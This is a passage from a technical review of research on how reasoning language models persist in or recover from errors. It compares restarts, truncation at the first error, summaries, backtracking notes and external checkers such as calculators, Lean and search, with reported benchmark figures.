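The no-draft scores come from the model before fine-tuning. When the model was given a wrong draft, fine-tuning closed about two thirds of the gap to the no-draft score on AIME 2024, about a fifth on the two HMMT sets and only 6% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning on the same training problems, with a reward for correct final answers, added 2 to 5 points and did not beat fine-tuning on any set.

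Dropping the instruction to check the draft worked at least as well. Without that instruction, and without further training, the original model scored 41.3%, 46.6%, 30.1% and 42.3% on the four sets when its context included a wrong draft.

Fine-tuning also made the model much worse at using correct drafts, with losses of 22 to 28 points. On three of the four sets, the fine-tuned model did worse with either kind of draft than the original model did with none. Some of this may be a general loss of ability, but Cheng and colleagues do not report how the fine-tuned model performs without a draft, which would help test this.

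Fine-tuning only imitates a reset, because the wrong draft stays in the context. A program could instead delete the draft as soon as the model labels it incorrect.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand whether a draft is right. Suppose the chance that it is right is *p*. On AIME 2025, the original GPT-OSS-20B has three options:

$$\text{accept the draft}: p,\qquad \text{start afresh}: 0.519,\qquad \text{check the draft}: 0.736\,p+0.188\,(1-p).$$

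If *p* is 0.519, accepting the draft and starting afresh are equally good, and checking gives only 0.472. Starting afresh is best when *p* is lower, and accepting the draft is best when it is higher. Checking is never the best option on this set or the other three, though a prompt that suits this model better could change the result.

### Mistakes from earlier turns

Errors can also build up over a long conversation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied this with a deliberately simple task. The model received a dictionary that paired common words with integers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

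If a model has the same chance *a* of getting each turn right, its chance of completing *t* turns without a mistake is $a^t$. With *a* at 99%, that chance stays above one half for 68 turns. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but without thinking its accuracy fell below one half within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns declined as the conversation went on.

To find out whether length or past mistakes caused the decline, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone had some effect, but very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell for models of every size as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

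A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Self-conditioning therefore means that old errors make new ones more likely. This is different from an old error persisting, which happens in this task whenever the model adds to a wrong total.

Sinha and colleagues also tested Gemma3-12B with a sliding window over past turns, and the model stayed accurate for longer when the window was shorter. This worked because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. If that total is wrong, though, it stays in the window, so the improvement comes from fewer new errors. In a proof or a search through documents, a sliding window could remove a condition that the model needs later.

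Asking the model to recheck its previous total in every turn worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself.

Thinking without any such instruction did remove self-conditioning. The Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, which partly resets the context. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

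When Sinha and colleagues removed the chains of thought from previous turns, models without this training stopped writing them altogether, presumably because the history now looked like a series of answers without reasoning.

These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose reasoning models did worse when given wrong drafts. The results probably differ because a draft contains an argument about the problem the model has to solve, whereas an old total is only a number, and the Qwen3 models did not refer back to it in their thinking.

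### Newer models and repeated mistakes

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 50 coding problems that each model had failed on its first try. They compared a fresh attempt with one in which a wrong solution appeared either in the model's five previous replies or as a suggestion from the user. Programmers face a similar choice when they decide whether to continue a conversation or open a new one. Accuracy was on average 36% lower with the wrong replies and 45% lower with the wrong suggestion than in the fresh attempt. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, the reductions were 37% and 39%.

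Most conversations don't contain five identical wrong replies to the same question, and the repetition also sets a pattern for the model to continue. In three small open models, one wrong reply reduced accuracy by 10–42%, and five reduced it by 24–62%. Two of the larger models are also imperfect evidence about long reasoning, because GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model and the researchers limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2,048 tokens of thinking.

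The models often repeated the planted mistake. After two wrong replies, 87% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers to GPQA questions matched the planted one, compared with the 33% expected from choosing randomly among the three wrong options. Nam and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how reliably a model solved a question from scratch and how well it did after seeing a wrong answer, so a model that can solve a question may still be misled by a wrong answer to it. Jia and Mu, by contrast, found that planted errors did more harm on harder benchmarks.

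Even a correct solution in the context can make a model's later attempts less varied. On three of five problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the same program in all 50 attempts after seeing a correct program in five previous replies. Without those replies in its context, it had written 13, 3 and 27 different programs for the three problems. Agreement between two attempts is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right if the model could see the first attempt when it made the second.

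The newest models in these experiments are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Stronger models have appeared since, and the small effects on Gemini 3 Pro suggest that the average drops may overstate the harm to them. But the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that stronger models may still have the problem.

Nam and colleagues also trained three small models to ignore mistakes in the context, using reinforcement learning with wrong answers planted in the prompts. When the context contained wrong earlier replies, accuracy was on average 43% higher than after the same training without planted errors. When the user made a wrong suggestion, it was 60% higher.

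The averages overstate the method's benefit, because ordinary training sometimes made a model much worse. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71.6% before training, 14.4% after ordinary training and 91.5% after training with planted errors. Qwen3-4B, which started out strongest on logical reasoning, gained nothing there from the planted errors. But on questions about social situations, with wrong earlier replies in its context, it scored 65.2% after training with planted errors and 47.3% after ordinary training.

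The training did not reliably help models correct their own wrong answers over successive attempts. Nam and colleagues point out that the model may be unable to solve these problems, so ignoring its earlier answer isn't enough. If the planted answers are always wrong, a model can also earn rewards by avoiding whatever the context suggests, which would lead it to wrong answers when the suggestion is right. These models learned to resist bare answers and suggestions, whereas reinforcement learning on wrong prefixes trains a model to recover from faulty reasoning.

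### Restarting from a summary

A summary can preserve progress that a fresh start would lose. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, built a system called Halo that restarts a model from a summary when its reasoning seems to become unstable. The warning sign is attention entropy, which measures how widely the model's attention is spread over the earlier text. At each step *t*, Halo converts the average entropy $H_t$ into a drift score and adds up the scores:

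$$d_t=-2.5+0.85\,H_t,\qquad \Omega_t=\sum_{k=1}^{t} d_k.$$

Focused attention lowers the total, and entropy above about 2.94 raises it. Once the total reaches a threshold (5 in the main setting), Halo interrupts the model. It then shows the same model its reasoning so far and asks it to extract the last mathematically verified conclusion and discard the rest. Halo deletes the old reasoning, gives the model only the question and this summary, and resets the total to zero.

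Halo's trigger responds to scattered attention, so it would not interrupt a model that makes an error such as "1024 mod 33 = 29" while its attention is sharply focused.

Li and colleagues describe the growth of error with a simplified model in which each step multiplies existing errors by a factor ρ and adds random noise of variance σ². After *N* steps, the total error variance is approximately

$$V_N\approx\rho^{2N}V_0+\sigma^2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\rho^{2k},$$

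where $V_0$ is the error at the start. They assume that a restart sets $V_0$ close to zero. If the summary contains the error, this assumption fails and the first term grows with every step. With an illustrative ρ of 1.05, the inherited variance is seven times as large after 20 steps.

One of the paper's examples contains such an error. The task is to find the smallest positive whole number *x* for which $\log_2(x^2-4x)>5$. This requires $x^2-4x-32>0$. The roots are −4 and 8, so the answer is 9. The trace gave the roots as about −4.4 and 8.4. The summary listed them under "Verified Progress" as −4.47 and 8.47, and the restarted model then looked for the smallest whole number above 8.47, which is also 9, so its final answer was right by luck. If the problem had said "at least 5" instead of "more than 5", the correct answer would have been 8, but the same summary would have led to 9. The summary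 had also removed the working that would have exposed the mistake.

It is hard to judge from the reported results how often this happens. Li and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are not reasoning models in the sense used here. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Halo solved 42.7% of the olympiad-level mathematics problems in Omni-MATH, compared with 12.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. With the 3.1 version of the model, the scores on the same benchmark were 83.4% and 76.8%. The change of version is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Two results for the 8-billion-parameter model with the same settings are also inconsistent, at 56.8% and 49.7%. In the first comparison, CoT-Valve, a method that only shortens the reasoning, reached 40.2% with about a third fewer tokens than Halo.

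Li and colleagues did not test how a false statement in a summary affects the model. The closest evidence is the rewriting experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which a model also passed on its own cleaned-up version of a failed attempt. On MMLU-Redux, the six models averaged 32.3% with the rewritten draft, 25.1% with the untouched draft and 63.7% with no draft, so rewriting removed less than a fifth of the harm. A summary may do less harm than a rewritten draft because it is shorter and leaves out more, but calling its contents verified could make the model less likely to question them. An experiment could show which effect is stronger by planting the same false statement in a summary and in a full trace, then comparing how often the model recovers from each.

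## Cutting the reasoning back to the first error and restarting

A partial restart keeps the original text up to the first error and removes the rest. It avoids a risk of summaries, in which the model rewrites its own earlier reasoning and can carry an error into the next attempt.

A program divides the trace into segments, usually paragraphs, and a verifier finds the first segment that contains a serious error. The program deletes that segment and everything after it, and the model then writes a new continuation from the remaining text.

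In the remainder problem, suppose the trace correctly gives the first two residues as 1 and 24, then gives the third as 29 instead of 27. Cutting at the third residue keeps the first two but deletes the fourth residue and the first product, which were correct and didn't depend on the error. Cutting one line too late would leave the 29 in place. Even a perfect cut puts the model back where it made the mistake, so a model that usually gets that residue wrong, say 80% of the time, will get it wrong in the same share of restarts.

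### Thinking traps

Chen and colleagues, who introduced the escape probability described earlier, based a restart method on it. They call an early wrong commitment a "thinking trap" when the later reasoning elaborates on it instead of revising it.

They collected 6,000 traces by running four reasoning models once on each of 1,500 mathematics problems that at least one of the models had failed. A program split the traces at paragraph breaks and merged pieces shorter than 200 characters. The AI judge described earlier then marked where the trap began and up to nine later segments in which the model questioned the error, checked it or tried another approach.

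Chen and colleagues used these labels and the measured escape probabilities to fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a controller. It reads a trace without knowing the correct answer, and predicts where the trap begins and how likely the reasoning model is to escape. The second prediction determines what happens next:

| Predicted escape probability | Action |
|---|---|
| 60% or more | Leave the trace alone |
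| Between 10% and 60% | Cut before the trap and continue with the usual settings |
| 10% or less | Cut before the trap and continue with more random sampling, or add a sentence telling the model to rethink the problem from scratch |

To test whether the location of the cut matters, they compared three places to cut and measured how often the new continuations reached the right answer:

| Model | At the trap | At a later attempt at repair | At random |
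|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 16.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5% | 6.7% | 4.3% |

This is the study's best evidence about persistence because it compares continuations with the error left in the prefix to continuations with the error removed. For GPT-OSS-20B, removing the error made a correct answer more than twice as likely as continuing from a point where the model was already trying to fix it. Even then, 82.5% of the continuations failed. The controller may have cut in the wrong place, or the model may have repeated the error or made a new one.

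The effect on overall accuracy was smaller. These are averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems and the science questions in GPQA:

| Model | Ordinary attempts | Best of four attempts, chosen by a scoring model | Adaptive restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.9% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 64.5% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.6% | 80.3% | 79.2% |

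The 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five sets. The largest model lost 5 points on two of them, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the restarts sometimes threw away nearly correct work.

Knowing when not to cut mattered a great deal. On the four sets with this comparison, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 71.5% with no intervention, 69.1% when it restarted at every detected trap, and 73.9% with the full method. Cutting every trace at a fixed point (25%, 50% or 75% of the way through) gave 72.6% to 73.1%, so roughly half to two thirds of this model's gain required no knowledge of where the error was. For Qwen3-4B, fixed cuts brought almost no improvement, while the full method added 2.4 points.

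### How many traps end in a wrong answer

Chen and colleagues found a trap in 89% of 484 failed traces. This figure leaves out every error that a model made and then repaired, so it is not a persistence rate, which would be the share of traps that led to failure.

Their own dataset contains many such repairs. On 140 of the problems, only the smallest model failed, so at most 140 traces for these problems ended in a wrong answer. Of all the traces for these problems, 231 contained a trap, which means at least 91 traces with a trap still ended in a right answer.

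The published counts also give a range for the persistence rate. Of the 6,000 traces across all 1,500 problems, 3,950 ended in a wrong answer. Technical failures removed 1,320 records, and 3,639 of the remaining traces contained a trap. Between 65% and 85% of these ended in a wrong answer, depending on how many of the lost records did. The rate would probably be lower on a more typical set of problems, since Chen and colleagues left out problems that all four models solved.

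### Finding the first error

The controller detected 78.8% of the traps in a test set of 358. It identified the exact segment for 29.1% of those it detected, or about 23% of all the traps, and came within three segments for 55.3%. It found the exact segment two thirds of the time in traces of ten segments or fewer, but only 5.5% of the time in traces of more than 60.

It could often predict a trap from the first fifth of a trace, with an AUROC above 0.7. However, it may have been detecting hard problems rather than errors. In the final dataset, 53% of traces contained a trap when three of the four models had solved the problem, compared with 100% when none had. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, showed that difficulty alone can help predict whether a solution is correct. Across 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the success of other attempts at the same problem predicted correctness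 with an AUROC of 0.873, without using the text of the trace.

Other methods also do worse on longer traces. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well language models judge the steps of AI agents that use tools. On the longest quarter of the agents' records, accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points, while accuracy in judging individual steps fell by only 4 to 13.

The first error is hard to find partly because it may look fine where it occurs. A model might make a false assumption in the third paragraph of its reasoning but not contradict the question until the twelfth. A verifier that reads forward and stops at the first visible problem would flag the twelfth paragraph, and cutting there would leave the assumption in place.

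*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to trace visible problems back to their source. A language model checks whether each step is supported by the earlier reasoning and whether it supports the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the method breaks that part of the trace into smaller steps and checks again. The language model then proposes possible origins and rewrites each one to see whether the inconsistency disappears.

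On 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, the method found the first error in 68% to 81% of the faulty solutions, depending on the language model used. On 450 medical traces, it found the first error in only 27% to 42% of the faulty traces and rejected 13% to 51% of the error-free ones. It usually did better than the alternatives, but a controller that relied on it for medical questions would often cut sound reasoning.

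A false alarm can affect many steps at once. In a case from *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a tool that checks reasoning against outside sources wrongly marked an early mathematical statement as false because it had retrieved a similar but different claim as evidence. The tool then flagged 18 consecutive steps because they depended on that statement. Outside evidence can help locate an error, but a restart based on this result would have deleted all 18 steps.

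*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why the location matters so much. It models possible solutions as a tree that branches at every step. With two options at each of 20 steps, the tree has about a million paths. Ruling out a wrong first step eliminates half of them, while ruling out one complete wrong solution eliminates only one.

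If a model makes each attempt at an *n*-step solution independently, it has to get every step right in a single attempt, so the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with *n*. Wolf and colleagues prove that this number is only roughly proportional to *n* if the model can find the earliest wrong step with some fixed probability and then avoid it. If the model can find errors only in the second half of its solutions, its chance of choosing the right first step does not improve during the first $2^{n/2}$ attempts.

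In this theory, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the delay between the first error and the step the model flags, but only in proportion to the number of times the model wrongly flags each correct step. The controller should therefore cut early when it is unclear where an error began.

The theory is idealised. It counts attempts instead of tokens, so it leaves out the extra computation needed to redo long passages. It also assumes that failed attempts stay in the context and that the model never resumes from a prefix it has marked as wrong. Wolf and colleagues found that real reasoning models do return to such prefixes, and that the resulting loops account for many failures.

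### Partial and complete restarts

The earliest possible cut is a complete restart, which doesn't require locating the first error. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with complete restarts given the same compute. Their earliest fixed cut kept the first quarter of the trace.

This omission matters because 44.4% of the traps they found were in the first fifth of the trace. A cut there keeps little text, so many of the partial restarts were close to full restarts. If GPT-OSS-20B had also solved 17.5% of the same problems from scratch, the advantage over later cuts would come entirely from removing the error, and keeping the earlier text would at best have saved some tokens.

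The restarts also used extra tokens, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from cutting the reasoning in the right place and how much from trying again.

In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared continuing with starting over. They took wrong answers from two small models, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the text, and had the models continue. For most of these answers, continuing from even the first 20% was much less likely to succeed than a fresh attempt. The continuations and fresh attempts did not use equal numbers of tokens.

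They then used reinforcement learning to teach models when to abandon a trace and start again from the question. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and a restart earned the estimated chance of success from scratch, so restarting was worthwhile only when continuing was less likely to succeed than starting over. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 60.5% on five benchmarks after this training, compared with 55.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning with a similar amount of generated text.

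That comparison let the model restart until it gave an answer. When Wang, Xu and colleagues instead counted each restart as one sample and took a majority vote, their method was consistently better only with more than 64 samples. With few samples it could do worse, because some of them were restarts that produced no answer.

Bulut made the comparison with equal numbers of tokens, using two small reasoning models on 89 mathematics problems. The experiment cut each trace at several points after *t* tokens and sampled continuations with a budget of *B* tokens. It then compared their success rate with that of fresh attempts given the whole amount:

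$$\text{advantage}(t)=\text{success}(\text{prefix of } t \text{ tokens},\,B \text{ more})-\text{success}(\text{no prefix},\,t+B).$$

Bulut looked most closely at 13 long prefixes from one of the models. In the nine cases with an exact token match, continuing from the prefix always beat starting over, by a median of 31 percentage points. But fresh attempts allowed up to 8,192 tokens reached a 75% success rate on 11 of the 13 problems. Across all 178 model-problem combinations, only one prefix met Bulut's criteria for providing something a fresh attempt could not.

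Keeping good reasoning therefore seems to save tokens more often than it makes a new solution possible. But these 13 prefixes had already led to the right answer in at least six of eight continuations, so they are weak evidence about text that comes just before a mistake. A direct test would cut failed traces at their first error and compare the continuations with fresh attempts that used the same total number of tokens.

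How much a complete restart can achieve also depends on the model. On problems that were not immediately easy for it, one of Bulut's two models solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. The other solved 10% to 12% regardless of the number of tokens.

### Leaving a note about the failed branch

Deleting the failed reasoning also removes the evidence that the approach failed, so the model may try it again. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by replacing the deleted text with a short note.

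The model was also trained to trigger the cut itself. It writes numbered steps and can issue a backtrack command at any point, naming an earlier step and giving a reason for returning to it. The software running the model then deletes everything after that step and inserts a note giving the reason for the failure, the first step of the abandoned branch and the step at which the branch failed.

Training began with correct solutions. The model then explored on its own, while a program with the exact rules of each task identified invalid steps and dead ends. Beresnev and colleagues turned these failures into examples of when to backtrack and how far. They compared the result with training on correct solutions alone:

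| Task | Correct solutions only | Failed branches included |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a route through a hidden network | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, expert difficulty | 48% | 66% |
| Mixed Sudoku with written explanations | 31% | 58% |
| Expert Sudoku with written explanations | 20% | 34% |
| Blocksworld, rearranging stacks of blocks | 29.4% | 50.4% |

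The scores put the gain on Blocksworld at 21 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 13.

The clearest evidence of recovery comes from the hidden network, where models could see only the exits from their current position and so often discovered a dead end several moves after the wrong turn. The model trained on failures backtracked about twice per problem, and 47.7% of these moves returned it to the last correct position. The model trained only on correct solutions backtracked about once every two problems.

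Most of the improvement on Blocksworld came from better planning rather than backtracking, as with Method A in the earlier example. A quarter of the tasks were solved only by the model trained on failures, and it backtracked in just over 11% of those successes.

Beresnev and colleagues describe three ways to handle a failed branch. The software can delete it completely, leave the backtrack command in the context, or replace the branch with a note. They report results only for training with and without notes, using the mixed Sudoku puzzles, and found that notes raised the share solved.

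This result is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of the note, because the models trained with notes also saw additional examples of how to continue after a failure. The researchers also did not report how often the models repeated a failed step, which would show whether the note prevented the error or brought it back. The note contains wrong text, and wrong drafts in the context can bias new attempts. It may do less harm here because it is short and its stated reason for the failure comes from a program that encodes the rules. In ordinary reasoning, the explanation of the failure could be a hallucination.

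An earlier method, described in Chen and Li (2024), *Toward Adaptive Reasoning in Large Language Models with Thought Rollback*, ran this risk. GPT-4 reviewed its reasoning after each step and listed any steps it judged wrong. The system then returned to the step before the first of these and started a new path, with GPT-4's analysis of the error added to the prompt. It also kept the old path running. It stopped after collecting eight solutions and took a weighted vote.

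On a sample of 900 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, GPT-4 solved 44.7% when told simply to think step by step. It solved 55.0% with rollback and 71.9% when the vote was added. The full system generated 35 times as many tokens as the simple prompt and processed 425 times as many input tokens. Chen and Li did not compare it with a vote over fresh attempts using equal compute, or with rollback without the error analysis. They acknowledge that the analysis is often wrong and that the system cannot identify which rollbacks were mistaken, so it keeps every path and chooses among them by vote.

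## Checking intermediate claims against outside evidence

A checker that uses outside evidence, such as a calculation, a document or a second model's judgment, depends less on the reasoning it checks than GPT-4 did when it reviewed its own steps. It can also supply facts the reasoning model never learned.

### From a claim to a repair

Suppose a trace on the remainder problem gives 1024 mod 33 as 29. A complete check has five stages:

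1. A program extracts a claim that is true or false by itself: dividing 1024 by 33 leaves 29.
2. It decides whether the claim needs checking. Plans, definitions and restatements of the question usually don't.
3. It obtains evidence, in this case by doing the division.
4. It judges the claim to be supported, unsupported or unknown.
5. The model corrects the claim and redoes every step that depends on it, which here means the three products.

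Systems differ in how they treat a claim when they find no evidence for or against it. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), checkers can return true, false or unknown, and the system interrupts the model only when the verdict is false. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* marks a claim as an error when sources are missing or conflict. That rule misses fewer false claims but leaves a human user to sort out the false alarms.

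The last stage is easy to get wrong, because a calculator that tests each line separately will flag the wrong remainder but pass the products that depend on it. One solution is to track dependencies, as *PRISM* (2026) does by telling the judging model to mark a step as wrong if it depends on a wrong step. The other is to interrupt the reasoning model before it uses the claim in later steps.

### Checking a claim before the model uses it

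A wrong answer doesn't show which line of the trace to fix. Bhat and colleagues tested how much it helps to check earlier. At regular intervals, their system copies the model, and the copy reads the trace so far and lists the values a checker needs, such as the moves made in a maze. Code tests these values while the original model keeps writing. If a test fails, the system discards whatever the original has written since the copy was made and adds an error message. After five failed corrections, it returns no solution.

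They compared this with checking only finished answers, using the same checkers and up to four attempts:

| Task | Only answers checked | Reasoning checked as well |
|---|---|---|
| Following a path through a maze | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Working out positions on a map | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Writing code in Verina | 64.0% | 76.5% |

In the maze task, the first error message raised the probability of a right answer from 40% to 88%. The copy of the model misread the trace in only 0.04% of maze states. Mazes are a favourable case because a move either obeys the rules or doesn't, whereas most claims in ordinary reasoning are harder to test.

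Early checks can also save tokens. On the Game of 24, the system used 61.6% as many tokens as an unchecked run, probably because the error messages ended unproductive lines of reasoning.

### What a good checker still misses

Suppose a trace contains 40 claims, five of them false, and a checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average, it flags four false claims and 1.75 true ones. If its misses are independent, it catches all five false claims only 33% of the time ($0.8^5$).

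The same checker would also raise at least one false alarm in 87% of traces with 40 true claims ($1-0.95^{40}$), so a system that restarted at every flag would interrupt most correct traces of this length.

Missing some errors does less harm when the errors depend on one another. If the first false claim leads to the other four, there is an 80% chance of catching it in time to prevent them.

If a second checker had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, flagging every claim that either one flags would raise the chance of catching all five errors to 82%. It would also nearly double the number of true claims flagged, from 1.75 to 3.4 per trace. But if both checkers always miss the same errors, as two copies of one model might, the second catches none that the first missed.

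Catching an error is also not enough to repair it. Bhat and colleagues model a trace that has gone wrong and has a probability γ of recovering at each step without help. A checker notices the error with probability β, and its feedback fixes the error with probability φ. The chance of recovery at each step is then

$$r=\beta\varphi+(1-\beta)\gamma.$$

With β at 80%, φ at 50% and γ at 10%, checking raises the chance of recovery from 10% to 42%. If a model already recovers half the time, the same checker doesn't improve its chance of recovery, and false alarms still disrupt correct reasoning. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues' adaptive restarts helped most of their models but made the largest one less accurate.

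### Calculation and code

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that checks ordinary mathematical reasoning without using a second model. The program looks for completed equations in the text as the reasoning model writes. It skips definitions and equations that seem to state a condition to solve, then compares the two sides of each remaining equation numerically, substituting sample values for any variables. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

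If the two sides differ, the system deletes anything written after the faulty equation. It then adds a sentence that begins with "Wait", points out the error and gives the two unequal values. The faulty equation stays in the context, and the model has to work out the correction itself. The system can interrupt up to three times per problem.

The researchers tested three models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each:

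| Model | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks | Answers interrupted | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

The last column comes close to measuring persistence. Elimelech and colleagues obtained it by running the same detector over the unchecked answers and comparing those it would have flagged with those it flagged and interrupted. The detector flagged a similar share of answers in both conditions, and accuracy on the unflagged answers hardly changed, so the improvement seems to come from recovering from errors rather than making fewer. Extra attempts probably don't explain it, because the checked answers used only 6–7% more tokens.

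The detector found an error in 22–72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. When the models were rerun with checking, 21–51% of those answers were corrected. Checking was probably responsible for fewer corrections than this range suggests, since a model that solves a problem only some of the time might have succeeded on the new run anyway. For the larger Qwen3 model, about 82% of the net gain came from problems it had solved in one, two or three of four unchecked attempts.

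The checker tests each equation by itself, so it can't detect a misread question or a correct calculation that starts from a false premise. It can also reject a true statement whose meaning depends on context. In the remainder problem, a trace might include "24 × 27 = 21" after stating that all results are mod 33, and the checker could reject it because it is false in ordinary arithmetic. The two Qwen3 models were also instruction-following versions, and reasoning models might have caught more of these errors unaided.

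*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi et al., 2026) extends mechanical checking beyond equations. A language model rewrites the trace as a kind of program that lists the premises of each step and expresses calculations in a form that a computer can run. A separate model call extracts the facts and constraints from the question without seeing the trace, because the model translating the trace might omit a constraint that the trace violates. The computer runs the calculations, tests the constraints and checks that each step relies only on earlier ones. A language model judges everything the computer can't. If a check fails, the original model receives an error report and tries again, with up to five rounds of checking.

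The table shows the results for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model that also did the translating and judging. In the "own questions" condition, the model drafted questions to check its own answer.

| Task | No checks | Own questions | VeryTrace | VeryTrace without mechanical checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Planning a robot's route | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% | 86.7% |
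| Working out family relationships from stories | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% | 67.9% |

The last column comes from a separate run in which the full system scored 90.0%, 90.3% and 69.4%. The improvement on AIME is only two problems out of 30. The gain in route planning is more convincing because that test had 300 tasks and a simulator that executed each plan.

Two weaker models also improved on all three tasks. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, solved eight AIME problems instead of one. But the stronger Qwen3 model wrote their error reports, so they may have benefited from its ability as well as from the checks.

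On ProcessBench, a set of solutions with labelled errors, the VeryTrace checker accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions to school mathematics problems and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. If a model kept producing wrong solutions and the checker's verdicts were independent, the chance of accepting one would rise to about 40% over five rounds. If the checker rejects all five, the procedure returns the model's next attempt unchecked.

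Zhong and colleagues did not compare their repair loop with a vote over fresh attempts, so some of its gains may come from trying again. Longer traces also need more checks, and each round repeats them.

The rules in a checker can also be incomplete. Bhat and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 turn a telecom company's written policy into code that checked an AI agent's actions. These checks raised the agent's success rate from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the policy didn't cover everything the agent had to get right. For example, it allowed refills of up to 2 GB of data, while the task required exactly 2 GB. The success rate reached 71.1% when the researchers added rules based on failures they had seen, and 87.7% when a small model also listed the actions each request called for.

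### Handing over the calculation

A model can also let a tool do a calculation instead of checking its own. *The Deterministic Horizon* measures the benefit on puzzles in which the model rearranges a row of items by swapping neighbours. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, twelve models solved 17–42% by reasoning and 76–94% with access to an exact solver.

Encouraging the models to think for longer was no substitute, adding about one percentage point. Telling them how many swaps the solution needed added 3.6 to 6.9 points.

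This experiment tests delegation, not error correction. The solver keeps errors out of the trace, as Method A did in the earlier example, so the results don't show how a model would respond if a checker rejected one of its steps. Because the solver is exact, a less reliable tool could achieve at most the same improvement. Even with an exact solver, the models failed to solve 6–24% of the puzzles because they made mistakes in formatting or copying information to and from the tool.

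### Formal proof

Proof assistants such as Lean can check mathematical steps that involve more than calculation. They accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. *Safe* (2025) uses a language model to translate individual reasoning steps into Lean. For example, if a step transforms an inequality, the original becomes the premise and the new one becomes the statement to prove. The model can skip steps that need no check or that Lean can't handle.

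Lean checks only the formal translation of a proof step. According to *FaithSieve* (2026), the translation has to target the same small inference as the written proof and express the same claim. Lean may accept a wrong step if the translation adds a convenient assumption, or be unable to prove a correct step if the translation leaves out a necessary one.

*LeanTutor* (2026), a system for checking students' proofs, has the same ambiguity. It translates proofs into Lean one step at a time and, for many kinds of Lean error, marks the student's step as wrong, even though the error may come from the translation. In a reasoning trace, a mistake like this would prompt the model to change a correct step.

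In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), a similar system, experts therefore judged separately whether each translation was faithful and whether each verdict was accurate. Of the 137 user-written proofs they reviewed, 57 contained at least one error, 56 were fully correct, and 24 contained only correct steps but were incomplete. Even a perfect check of every step would have found nothing wrong with those 24.

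### Looking up facts

A model can't establish by calculation which document RFC 3866 replaced. In the earlier trace, the model made up a search for this. A real search would have had a good chance of finding the document's correct title.

Gekhman and colleagues used real searches to check facts in reasoning traces and choose between the traces, but they did not use the results to repair them. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much repair might help. If correcting the false facts made the flawed traces as accurate as traces without false facts for the same question, their accuracy would rise from about 26% to 31% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 32% to 37% on EntityQuestions. Under that assumption, even perfect fact-checking would leave most of these answers wrong, often because the model doesn't know the answer. Searching for the answer directly could help more.

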